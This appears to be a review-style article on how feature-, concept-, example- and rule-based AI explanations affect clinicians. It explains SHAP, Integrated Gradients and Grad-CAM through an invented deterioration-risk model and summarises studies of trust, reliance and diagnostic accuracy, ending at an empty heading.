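# Feature-, concept-, example- and rule-based explanations for users of high-stakes AI systems

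## The types of explanation and the effects measured in users

An explanation of an AI prediction is information about why the model made that prediction, given to the person who must decide what to do about it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops such explanations. It exists because many accurate machine-learning models, especially neural networks, are "black boxes" that combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow by inspecting the model. High-stakes decisions are those where a mistake does serious harm, such as diagnosing a disease, granting a loan or judging whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of what researchers know about professional users comes from medicine.

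In hospitals, predictions usually reach clinicians through a clinical decision support system, which is software that makes predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. It may flag a mole as a probable melanoma, or warn that a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to need intensive care within a day. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice in late 2024.

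### Why a clinician may want a reason

When a system gives the reason for a risk score, a clinician can check that reason instead of simply following or ignoring the score. For example, if an alert is based on a respiratory rate of 26 but the nurse at the bedside counts 16, somebody has probably mistyped a value, and the clinician can discount the alert in seconds.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 interview study with doctors and nurses, seven interviewees said the need for an explanation depends on circumstances, mostly on how complicated the patient and the decision are. One paediatric nurse saw little need for an explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed, but more when it has to distinguish pneumonia from a chronic lung disease that resembles it. A senior nurse thought junior staff need explanations most because they are still learning. Seven interviewees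 expected explanations to help them when they are overloaded, or to prompt a safety check.

In the same interviews, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth". Another senior doctor, imagining a plausible explanation for an output, said "obviously I would have to rethink". Both were judging the explanation by how well it agreed with medical knowledge. That agreement does not show whether the explanation described the model correctly, which a clinician at the bedside has almost no way to check.

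Clinicians also ask about thresholds. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, a 2025 interview study, they wanted to see which variables lay behind a diagnostic output and how its categories had come about. One asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" An explanation of a single prediction will rarely answer that question, since people usually choose the cutoff after the model is built.

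Other users want different things from an explanation. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a paper from IBM's research division, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suggest that a doctor may benefit from seeing similar cases with the same diagnosis, while a rejected loan applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and how to reverse it. A regulator cares about how the whole system behaves. Needs differ even within one ward. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly. Some people also have a legal claim to an explanation, whether or not it helps anyone make a decision. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) notes that the European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved"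 for people affected by automated systems.

### One invented patient and four types of explanation

A made-up model can illustrate how the types differ. It predicts the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate (die or need a transfer to intensive care) within 24 hours. The model starts every patient at 5%. It adds 6 percentage points if the respiratory rate exceeds 20 breaths a minute, and 4 points if blood lactate, which tends to build up when tissues get too little oxygen, exceeds 2 millimoles per litre. If both values exceed their limits, it adds a further 6 points. Heart rate is an input but has no effect on the prediction. The hospital's alert threshold is 15%.

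| | Lactate 2 or below | Lactate above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate 20 or below | 5% | 9% |
| Respiratory rate above 20 | 11% | 21% |

The patient has a respiratory rate of 26 and a lactate of 3.0. The score is therefore 5 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 21%, and the alert goes off.

A feature is one input to a model, such as a patient's lactate value or a region of pixels in a scan. A feature-based explanation uses scores or highlights to show how much each feature contributed to a prediction, which many papers call attribution. A concept-based explanation explains the prediction in terms that people in the field already use, such as "irregular border" for a mole, instead of raw inputs. An example-based explanation shows cases, such as similar past patients or a typical case of the predicted class. A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement of conditions that are enough for the prediction.

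| Type | Explanation of the 21% score |
|---|---|
| Feature-based | Respiratory rate +9 points, lactate +7, heart rate 0, on top of a baseline of 5 |
| Concept-based | Fast breathing, together with signs of poor oxygen supply to the tissues |
| Example-based | Of the ten past patients most like this one, two deteriorated |
| Rule-based | If respiratory rate is above 20 and lactate is above 2, the model raises an alert |

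The scores of +9 and +7 in the table each include half of the 6 points for the combination. Those points belong to neither feature alone, so a feature-based method needs a convention for dividing them. The concept-based line credits the model with the concept of oxygen supply, which the model does not represent. In a real system, either the model or a second program that examines it would have to detect the concept. The step from feature to concept is much larger for an image than for a few laboratory values, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist.

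The four lines are compatible, but a reader learns different things from each. Someone with only the feature scores knows that breathing counted for more than lactate, but cannot tell that neither value alone would have set off the alert. The rule shows the combination but leaves out the score. Only the similar patients show what happened to actual people, but they do not show which of the patient's values mattered.

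Another form, the counterfactual explanation, is a changed version of the case for which the model would predict something else. Two simple counterfactuals for this patient are a respiratory rate of 20 or less, which would lower the score to 9%, and a lactate of 2 or less, which would lower it to 11%. Either change would bring the score below the alert line. These counterfactuals describe the model's output and don't guarantee that making either change would help the patient.

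Explanations of real models are more complicated and less exact than these. The model in Brown and colleagues' study performs the same task as the toy model, but it is a neural network that reads 55 features at many points in time, and the researchers trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions. Its alert line was the 95th percentile of risk. For one example patient, the feature-based explanation gave the oxygen supplied 25.8 hours after admission a score 4.5 standard deviations above the average of everything else. The rule had four conditions: lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours and, at 25.8 hours, a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and an oxygen setting above 21, which in practice means any oxygen beyond room air. The counterfactual replaced four of the patient's measurements, with a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less supplied oxygen and a higher blood pressure.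 Unlike the toy model's rule, which holds without exception, the real rule means only that other changes are unlikely to take the patient below the alert line.

### How an explanation relates to the model

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. The four percentages in the first table above are a complete global explanation of the invented model. The feature scores and the counterfactuals are local because they concern a patient with a rate of 26 and a lactate of 3.0. Rules have elements of both, since the rule that accompanies one patient's alert is true of every patient who meets its conditions.

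The invented model is also interpretable, meaning that a person can read its workings. Short rule lists and small decision trees are the usual examples. If a neural network with a million weights had learned the same behaviour, returning 5, 9, 11 or 21% in the same circumstances, nobody could read that behaviour off the weights. Someone would have to compute an explanation after training, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. One way is to change the inputs and watch the output. Another is to train and read a surrogate, Arya and colleagues' term for a simpler model that approximates the first.

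Post-hoc methods raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, as opposed to how convincing it looks. If the invented patient's heart were beating fast, a careless post-hoc method might list heart rate among the causes of the alert. A clinician would probably accept that explanation, because a fast heart rate is a recognised sign that a patient is getting worse. It would fit medical knowledge better than an explanation that left heart rate out, but it would be false, because the model ignores heart rate. The doctor who promised to rethink on hearing a plausible explanation would then be doing so because of a factor that played no part in the alert.

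An interpretable model avoids this problem because the explanation and the model are the same thing, but it can still be wrong about patients. If the true risk for someone with fast breathing and raised lactate were 40%, a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's 21% estimate would still leave the clinician with too low a number.

Researchers can test faithfulness computationally, without users, and Arya and colleagues include such a measure in the software toolkit that accompanies their paper. Measuring the effects on users requires experiments with people, which are scarcer. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 20% of evaluation projects in the field involve human subjects.

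### Why published classifications disagree

The definitions above are common, but researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations. In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) attribute some of the variety to the number of disciplines that contribute to the field. They also cite Timo Speith, who has studied the competing schemes and warns that confusion over them may delay the social benefits of explainable AI. This confusion becomes more serious when someone tries to combine the results of many experiments.

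Some authors sort explanations by form. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading models. It uses headings such as attribution-based, example-based, concept-based and rule-based, and puts counterfactuals under example-based. Brown and colleagues also sort by form, but in their experiment they treat counterfactuals as a separate type, alongside attribution and rules.

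Others classify explanations by the question a user might ask the model. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 27 articles, adopts this approach from an earlier scheme by Mohseni and colleagues. Feature-based explanations answer "why?", "why not?" and "how?". Examples answer "what else?" by showing other cases with a similar outcome. Counterfactuals answer "how to?" by showing how to get a different result. Haag groups anchor explanations with counterfactuals. An anchor is an if-then rule of the kind Brown and colleagues generated, and most authors would call it rule-based. Haag argues that the two are logical opposites with a similar purpose, because a counterfactual shows a change that alters the prediction and an anchor shows which changes do not.

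Arya and colleagues sort explanations with a decision tree that separates, among other things, explanations of data from explanations of models, and local explanations from global ones. They count counterfactuals as feature-based explanations. Ma lists features, examples, rules and counterfactuals as four kinds of local explanation, but notes that some surveys treat counterfactuals as separate from local explanations, on the grounds that counterfactuals do not directly explain the model's prediction.

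| Source | Where counterfactuals go | Where if-then rules go |
|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues | With feature-based explanations | Learned rule sets count as interpretable models |
| Ma | A type of their own | A type of their own |
| Ud Din and colleagues | With example-based explanations | A type of their own, except anchors, which go with attribution |
| Haag | A type of their own, which also holds anchors | Anchors go with counterfactuals |
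| Brown and colleagues | A type of their own | A type of their own |

A counterfactual can reasonably be classed as an example-, feature- or rule-based explanation, depending on how it is presented. In the counterfactual here, the invented patient's respiratory rate is 20, which is 6 lower than the real patient's. Written out as a full patient record beside the real one, it is an example, and a clinician would compare the two much as they would any pair of patients. Written as "respiratory rate: 6 lower", it describes a single feature. It also has something in common with a rule, because it shows where the alert threshold lies.

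Researchers also disagree, to a lesser extent, about whether example-based explanations are global or local. Haag labels them global, while Arya and colleagues treat similar cases as local. Ma allows both and says the answer depends partly on timing. Representative cases shown while users are first learning about a system help them understand the model as a whole, whereas cases similar to the current patient relate to the current prediction. Ma's view seems the most sensible. The ten past patients in the earlier table were chosen for their similarity to one person, and a different patient would have a different ten.

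Differences in classification cause problems when reviewers pool results. Suppose one experiment finds that counterfactuals raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, and another of the same size finds that similar past cases have no effect. A reviewer who classifies both as example-based will report an average gain of 4 points, which matches neither result. A reviewer who classifies counterfactuals as feature-based will report that example-based explanations have no effect.

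In their imaging review, Ud Din and colleagues list ten uses of example-based methods, five of which are counterfactuals. The experiment they treat as their strongest evidence for example-based explanations compared counterfactual images with two kinds of feature highlighting. It had 118 participants, none of them medical experts, and did not test retrieval of similar patients. Under Arya and colleagues' scheme, all three explanations would count as feature-based. A hospital that read that example-based explanations do well and bought a system for finding similar past scans would be relying on evidence about a different product.

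The same review also misclassifies a rule-based method. Its list of individual methods puts anchors among the techniques that score features by altering the inputs, even though the description beside them mentions if-then rules. Anyone counting the evidence on rules would have to move anchors back into that category.

Moving a type of explanation to a different category does not always change the result. Haag's estimates for counterfactuals and for examples were close and statistically indistinguishable, so merging them would have made little difference. Readers can see this only because Haag reported the two separately. Reviewers would do better to publish results for narrow types, such as counterfactual images or retrieved cases, and let readers group them.

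### Understanding, rated and tested

Model understanding is a user's ability to say why the model gave an output and to predict what it will do next. Rong and colleagues, who surveyed 97 papers with user studies, describe it as the user's mental model of how the system works, which grows with use and clear explanations. Researchers measure it in two different ways.

The easier way to measure users' understanding of a model is to ask them how far they agree with a statement such as "this explanation helped me understand how the model makes predictions", usually on a five-point scale. This measures self-rated, or subjective, understanding. Researchers can also test users, which takes more work. In the most common test, called forward simulation, users see a new case and predict the model's output. In other tests, they predict which features the model will weigh most heavily.

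A user can also understand an explanation without understanding the model, as the invented patient shows. Suppose a clinician correctly reads that respiratory rate contributed 9 points and lactate 7, then has to predict the score for the same patient with a lactate of 1.8. Subtracting 7 from 21 gives 14%, but the model would give 11%, because the lower lactate removes the bonus for the combination as well as lactate's own 4 points. Brown and colleagues separate the two kinds of understanding in their questionnaire, with one item about the model and another about the explanation, but both items rely on clinicians' self-reports.

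*Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) bears most directly on how far such reports can be trusted. A single investigator interviewed 27 clinicians about an AI system that reads optical coherence tomography scans (detailed cross-sections of the retina) for eye damage caused by cancer drugs. After an introduction to the basic ideas of AI and some realistic scenarios, the clinicians worked through the system's outputs and answered questions about their understanding and trust. According to Ud Din and colleagues, who included the study in their review, comprehension varied considerably across six kinds of output, and clinicians often overestimated how much they had understood.

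The review calls these participants ophthalmologists, but Wysocki and colleagues describe a more mixed group of ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. The difference matters a little because an oncologist would probably find a retinal scan harder to interpret than an eye specialist would, with or without AI. The review reports the direction of the gap but not its size. It also concludes that self-reports "systematically overestimate" comprehension and benefit, which is a strong claim to base on the 27 interviews and one eye-tracking experiment.

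In a survey of 97 papers, Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to raise users' subjective understanding but have mixed effects on their tested understanding. Their survey lists 22 papers that measured subjective understanding and 25 that measured objective understanding, but only nine that measured both. Only those nine could have revealed a gap between what users thought they understood and what they did understand. High clarity ratings therefore suggest that users liked an explanation, but are poor evidence that they could predict the model's output.

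### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is a user's belief that the system's advice is good, though definitions vary. In their survey, Rong and colleagues define it as a combination of confidence in the model's accuracy, comfort in using it, and willingness to let it decide. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, sometimes with a standard one such as the Trust in Automation scale.

Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice, and it can differ from the trust a user reports. A doctor may give a system five out of five on a questionnaire and then ignore its advice, or express scepticism and still accept the advice repeatedly. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Rong and colleagues, for example, count the rate at which users agree with a system's advice as an observed measure of trust, although it measures reliance.

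Higher trust is not in itself a good result, because the AI's advice may be wrong. In interviews by Wysocki and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' trust when the AI's outputs matched expert opinion. In complicated scenarios where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians rightly trusted it less after seeing explanations, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. An average across all the scenarios would have hidden these differences.

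Researchers distinguish appropriate reliance, in which users follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, from over-reliance (also called automation bias), in which they follow wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice gets less attention but can harm a patient just as easily.

The rate at which users agree with a system is not enough to show how good their decisions are. For example, if a system gives ten alerts, eight correct and two false, a clinician who follows the correct alerts and dismisses the false ones agrees with it 80% of the time and makes ten good decisions. A second clinician who follows both false alerts and six of the correct ones also agrees 80% of the time, but makes six good decisions. A third who follows every alert agrees 100% of the time and makes eight good decisions. Ranking the clinicians by agreement would put the third first and the other two level.

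To measure over-reliance, an experiment has to include wrong advice, and the researchers have to know which advice is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe two common designs. Researchers can plant cases that the model has misclassified and count how often clinicians follow its advice, or they can compare clinicians' performance on cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images with the help of an AI model. They measured trust, reliance and performance separately and added a new measure of appropriate reliance.

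Brown and colleagues measured what they call influence, which lies between belief and behaviour. Clinicians ranked the five features they thought most indicative of a patient's danger, saw an explanation, and could then change the ranking. The number of changes shows whether the explanation altered how clinicians thought about the patient, but not whether the alteration was an improvement.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. The meaning of a gain in accuracy depends mainly on which groups are compared. If doctors with an AI prediction and an explanation outperform doctors with neither, the prediction alone may account for the gain. Comparing them with doctors who see only the prediction isolates the effect of the explanation. Haag reports the two comparisons separately, and the gain is much larger in the comparison with unaided users.

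Researchers most often study the outcomes that are easiest to measure. Of the 51 imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 41 looked at clinicians' understanding and 36 at their trust. Only 11 considered safety or automation bias, and six of those measured it directly.

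## Feature-based explanations: scoring the inputs

Researchers have tested feature-based explanations with clinicians more than any other type. In medical imaging, 37 of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used them. For vital signs and laboratory results, the scores usually appear as a bar chart. For a scan, where the inputs are pixels, they appear as a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the highest-scoring regions.

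### Shapley values and SHAP

The invented ward patient's score of 21% is 16 points above the baseline of 5%, and a scoring method has to divide those points among the features, including the six that come from the combination. The best-known method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which treats the features as the players and the prediction as their winnings.

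The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the total number of features. The term v(S) is the model's output when it receives the patient's real values for the features in S and baseline values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket weights that change so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

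For the invented patient, the baseline values are a normal respiratory rate and a normal lactate. Heart rate can wait, since it never changes the output. That leaves two possible orders:

| Order of adding the real values | Respiratory rate adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate, then lactate | 11 − 5 = 6 | 21 − 11 = 10 |
| Lactate, then respiratory rate | 21 − 9 = 12 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
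| Average | 9 | 7 |

The two averages add up to the 16 points above baseline. Heart rate scores 0 because it adds nothing in any order. Shapley proved that only his formula has these two properties, treats interchangeable players equally, and gives consistent results when two games are added together.

There are usually too many sets to evaluate them all. The ward model in Brown and colleagues' study has 55 features, which form 2⁵⁵ sets, or about 36 quadrillion, even without counting each point in time separately. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

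### Integrated Gradients

For neural networks, scores based on gradients take less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. A gradient alone can be misleading. If a model's risk score rises with lactate and then levels off, the gradient for lactate is zero for a patient on the plateau, even though lactate is the reason the score is high.

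Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan dealt with this problem in 2017 with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline case to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the real case and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the case moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real values. In practice a computer takes the gradient at a few dozen points along the line and averages them.

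The invented model jumps at its limits, so it has no useful gradients, but we can write a smooth version. Let r be 0 for a normal respiratory rate and 1 for the patient's rate, and let l do the same for lactate. The score 5 + 6r + 4l + 6rl then gives the same four percentages at the corners. The gradient for respiratory rate is 6 + 6l, which averages 9 as l goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for lactate is 4 + 6r, which averages 7 as r goes from 0 to 1. These averages are the Integrated Gradients scores, and they match the Shapley values. Like Shapley values, Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference from the baseline.

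Someone has to choose that baseline. For a patient record, it might be a set of normal values. For an image, many programs use a black picture, which is a poor choice for some scans. The formula multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero. Air looks dark on a chest radiograph, and a radiologist checking for a collapsed lung looks for that dark area. A blurred copy of the scan or an average over several baselines avoids this problem, but neither is inherently correct.

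### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

Most clinical heatmaps come from a different method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It appeared in 20 of the imaging studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, against nine for SHAP and six for Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM does not score pixels directly. It works on the last convolutional layer of an image-reading network, near the end of the calculation, in five steps:

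1. The layer produces a stack of small grids, often 7 cells by 7. Each grid has high values wherever the image contains some pattern that the network learned in training.
2. The program computes the gradient of one diagnosis's score, say pneumonia, with respect to every cell in every grid.
3. It averages the gradients within each grid. The average becomes that grid's weight, which is positive if the pattern raises the pneumonia score and negative if the pattern lowers it.
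4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero.
5. It stretches the result to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. In a cell where their values are 3 and 2, the total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the cell lights up. In a cell where the values are 0 and 4, the total is −1, which is set to 0. This second cell held evidence against pneumonia, but it looks the same on the heatmap as an empty corner of the picture.

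The heatmap is also coarser than it looks. If a 7-by-7 grid covers an image 224 pixels wide, each cell represents 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth edges of the coloured patches come from the stretching in the last step and don't show the exact outline of a lesion.

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores individual pixels. A plain map of pixel gradients is speckled, because gradients vary erratically between neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and computes a gradient map for every copy. It then averages the maps, which removes most of the speckle.

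### How the scores can mislead

All of these methods can calculate correctly and still mislead a clinician. One reason is that the explanation depends on the choice of baseline. On a respiratory ward, where most patients breathe fast, a hospital might reasonably compare the invented patient with someone who has a high respiratory rate, a normal lactate and a score of 11%. Lactate now accounts for the whole 10-point difference and respiratory rate for none of it, even though the patient, the model and the 21% score haven't changed.

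Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the patient has a fast heart rate, which in this hospital always occurs together with fast breathing. Some versions of SHAP estimate a hidden value from the visible ones instead of replacing it with a normal value, to avoid giving the model impossible combinations. When only the fast heart rate is visible, they fill in fast breathing too, and the output rises from 5% to 11%. Heart rate then gets credit for an increase that came entirely from respiratory rate.

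| Convention | Respiratory rate | Lactate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a patient whose values are all normal | +9 | +7 | 0 |
| Compare with a patient who already breathes fast | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Normal baseline, but estimate hidden values from visible ones | +4 | +8 | +4 |

The version in the last row produces the plausible but false explanation from the earlier example, which attributes the alert partly to heart rate. The version in the first row avoids this, but it tests the model on patients with a racing heart and slow breathing, who could not exist in this hospital. Neither version helps with duplicate inputs. If a record contains both a nurse's count and a monitor's count of the same breaths, one trained model may use the first and another the second. The two models would make identical predictions for every patient whose counts agree, but their explanations would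 give different causes.

Methods also differ in how much of a single model's output they attribute to each input. Suppose the bonus for the combination in the smooth version of the invented model grows with the square of lactate, so the score is 5 + 6r + 4l + 6rl². This patient's output is still 21%, and the baseline is still 5%.

| Method | Respiratory rate | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 9 | 7 |
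| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 |
| Plain gradient | 12 | 16 |

A clinician using the first method would conclude that breathing mattered more than lactate, one using the second that they mattered equally, and one using the third that lactate mattered more. Each conclusion is correct for what its method measures. Shapley values compare the patient's readings with normal ones, whereas the plain gradient measures how a slight further rise in a reading would change the model's output. A clinician shown the scores as a bar chart on a ward computer is unlikely to see this difference explained.

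One sensible response is to test several methods on the model before showing any of them to clinicians. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) did this for a network that grades brain tumours. They compared 16 methods by how truthfully each reflected the network's decisions, and chose SmoothGrad.

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show what the network found in the highlighted region. One neurosurgeon in the study asked of a coloured patch, "What does that (color map region) mean?" The surgeon wondered whether it marked dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no colour. Other maps covered only part of the tumour's edge, or highlighted areas outside it. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance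 in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar complaint from radiologists assessing suspicious findings in breast images. The heatmap mostly marked the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were examining the lesion itself, and they found the display unintuitive at first.

### Do heatmaps make clinicians more accurate?

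The neurosurgeon study is the most informative test because it separates the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the prediction. The participants were 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. Each read up to 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For every scan, they first gave their own answer, then could revise it after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing the SmoothGrad heatmap. The AI was right on 88% of the scans.

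| Stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% |
| After seeing the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| After also seeing the heatmap | 88.5% |

The prediction produced a clear gain (p = 0.002). The further 0.8 points from the heatmap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Neither reliably raised the surgeons above the 88% that the AI achieved alone.

The counts of individual decisions show why. Surgeons changed 44 of 759 answers after seeing the AI's prediction, always to agree with it, and 36 of those changes were correct. After seeing the heatmap, they changed only 13, nine correctly and four wrongly. On the scans the AI got wrong, surgeons working alone were right in 50 of 89 decisions. That fell to 42 after they saw the AI's answer and rose only to 43 after they saw the heatmap. If the heatmaps had exposed the AI's mistakes, the surgeons should have regained most of the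 eight correct decisions they had lost.

The study's design may understate what heatmaps can do. Surgeons had already answered twice before they saw the heatmap, and people are reluctant to change an answer they have just confirmed. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A study that showed the heatmap before the prediction could have produced different results.

However, other tests of computed heatmaps had similar results. Sayres and colleagues (2019, cited in Jin, Fatehi and colleagues) gave doctors Integrated Gradients maps for grading diabetic eye disease and found no improvement beyond the prediction alone. Natali and colleagues (2023, described in Ud Din and colleagues' review) had 16 orthopaedists read images with AI predictions, and adding colour-coded heatmaps did not make them more accurate. In Jungmann and colleagues' breast imaging study, the heatmap alone did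 not help either. Accuracy rose by 2.8% when the radiologists saw a heatmap together with the AI's certainty (p = 0.045), and the certainty had the most effect on their willingness to change a diagnosis. The study had only four readers, so the gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Ud Din and colleagues' review also describes two studies with more favourable results. Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps from a lower layer of the network, in traditional colours, led to higher accuracy than maps from a higher layer. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three centres with a system that used Grad-CAM. The review gives that gain for the system as a whole, so it is unclear how much the heatmap contributed.

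### Showing a location without explaining the prediction

Two studies that often appear in discussions of heatmaps showed clinicians where disease might be. The locations did not come from scoring the inputs of a diagnostic model, so the studies did not test feature-based explanations.

In Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without AI, then ten in each of four conditions with increasingly detailed AI output. The first condition gave only the suggested diagnosis. The second added a probability for each diagnosis, the third added the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth marked that location at low and high confidence.

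Clinicians did better with any version of the AI than without it, but adding more detail to the AI's output did not help. Accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis alone and hardly changed when the AI also showed probabilities. It fell by 7.3 percentage points when the AI showed the tumour's location, and was still 6.8 points lower in the most detailed condition. Clinicians also took longer in that condition and rated it as less understandable. Trust did not change significantly at any stage.

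These results are a reason to avoid crowded screens, but they provide little evidence about Grad-CAM or SHAP. The location came from a separate part of the system that outlines tumours, so it showed where a tumour seemed to be, not which pixels had led to the diagnosis. Everyone also saw the conditions in the same order, so tiredness in the later rounds can't be distinguished from harm caused by the extra detail.

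In the other study, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (2020), Carlile, Hurt and colleagues gave physicians in working emergency departments at two Californian hospitals a coloured overlay for chest radiographs during the first wave of COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues describe the overlay as a Grad-CAM heatmap and report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. But Carlile and colleagues describe a segmentation network, which estimates the probability of pneumonia-like changes at each pixel, so the overlay showed the model's prediction itself.

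In 41 of 202 survey responses (20%), physicians said that the overlay had contributed to a decision. Twelve of those responses mentioned the treatment plan, eleven diagnostic testing and six the final diagnosis. Several physicians said that the overlay had prompted them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive. The study by Carlile and colleagues shows that doctors will consult such a display during a crisis and occasionally act on it, but it had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the decisions were better.

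### When the advice is wrong

A heatmap could in principle expose a system's error. If the map for a cancer prediction highlights a label in the corner of the scan, a radiologist should know to ignore the prediction.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms and scored each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. In one part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to see the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, or with a heatmap and a bar chart. The chart showed how much properties such as the shape and margin of a mass supposedly counted towards the result.

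Across the study, radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The three explanation groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, but they looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

The experiment used no AI. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps and rated the properties in the bar charts, while participants believed they were using a real system. The result therefore concerns how people react to this kind of display, not whether Grad-CAM or SHAP is accurate. If anything, a heatmap drawn by an expert should be easier for radiologists to use than one from a network. Part of the 50-point gap may be due to harder images among those with wrong suggestions.

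*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a larger experiment published in the medical journal JAMA, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with AI predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

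| Help | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, a difference well within chance. This experiment did much to weaken the idea that an explanation alone is a safeguard. However, its clinicians used the models only in a short online survey, so they could not learn how a model tends to behave, as they might over months of use.

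Later work has looked more closely at what clinicians do when advice is wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a monitor. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation alongside four explanations, one of which showed the importance of each feature, and could change the doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

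Physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. The physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dose without turning to the explanations to find out what. All four explanations were on the screen together, so the result cannot be attributed to feature scores.

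Ud Din and colleagues report that six imaging studies measured safety directly and two of them found an improvement. One of the two showed clinicians similar past cases and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, so neither relied on highlighting features. In another of the six, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians saw several kinds of explanation, including SHAP. Their compliance with the AI was 86%, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases that it had misclassified.

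### Why clinicians still rate them well

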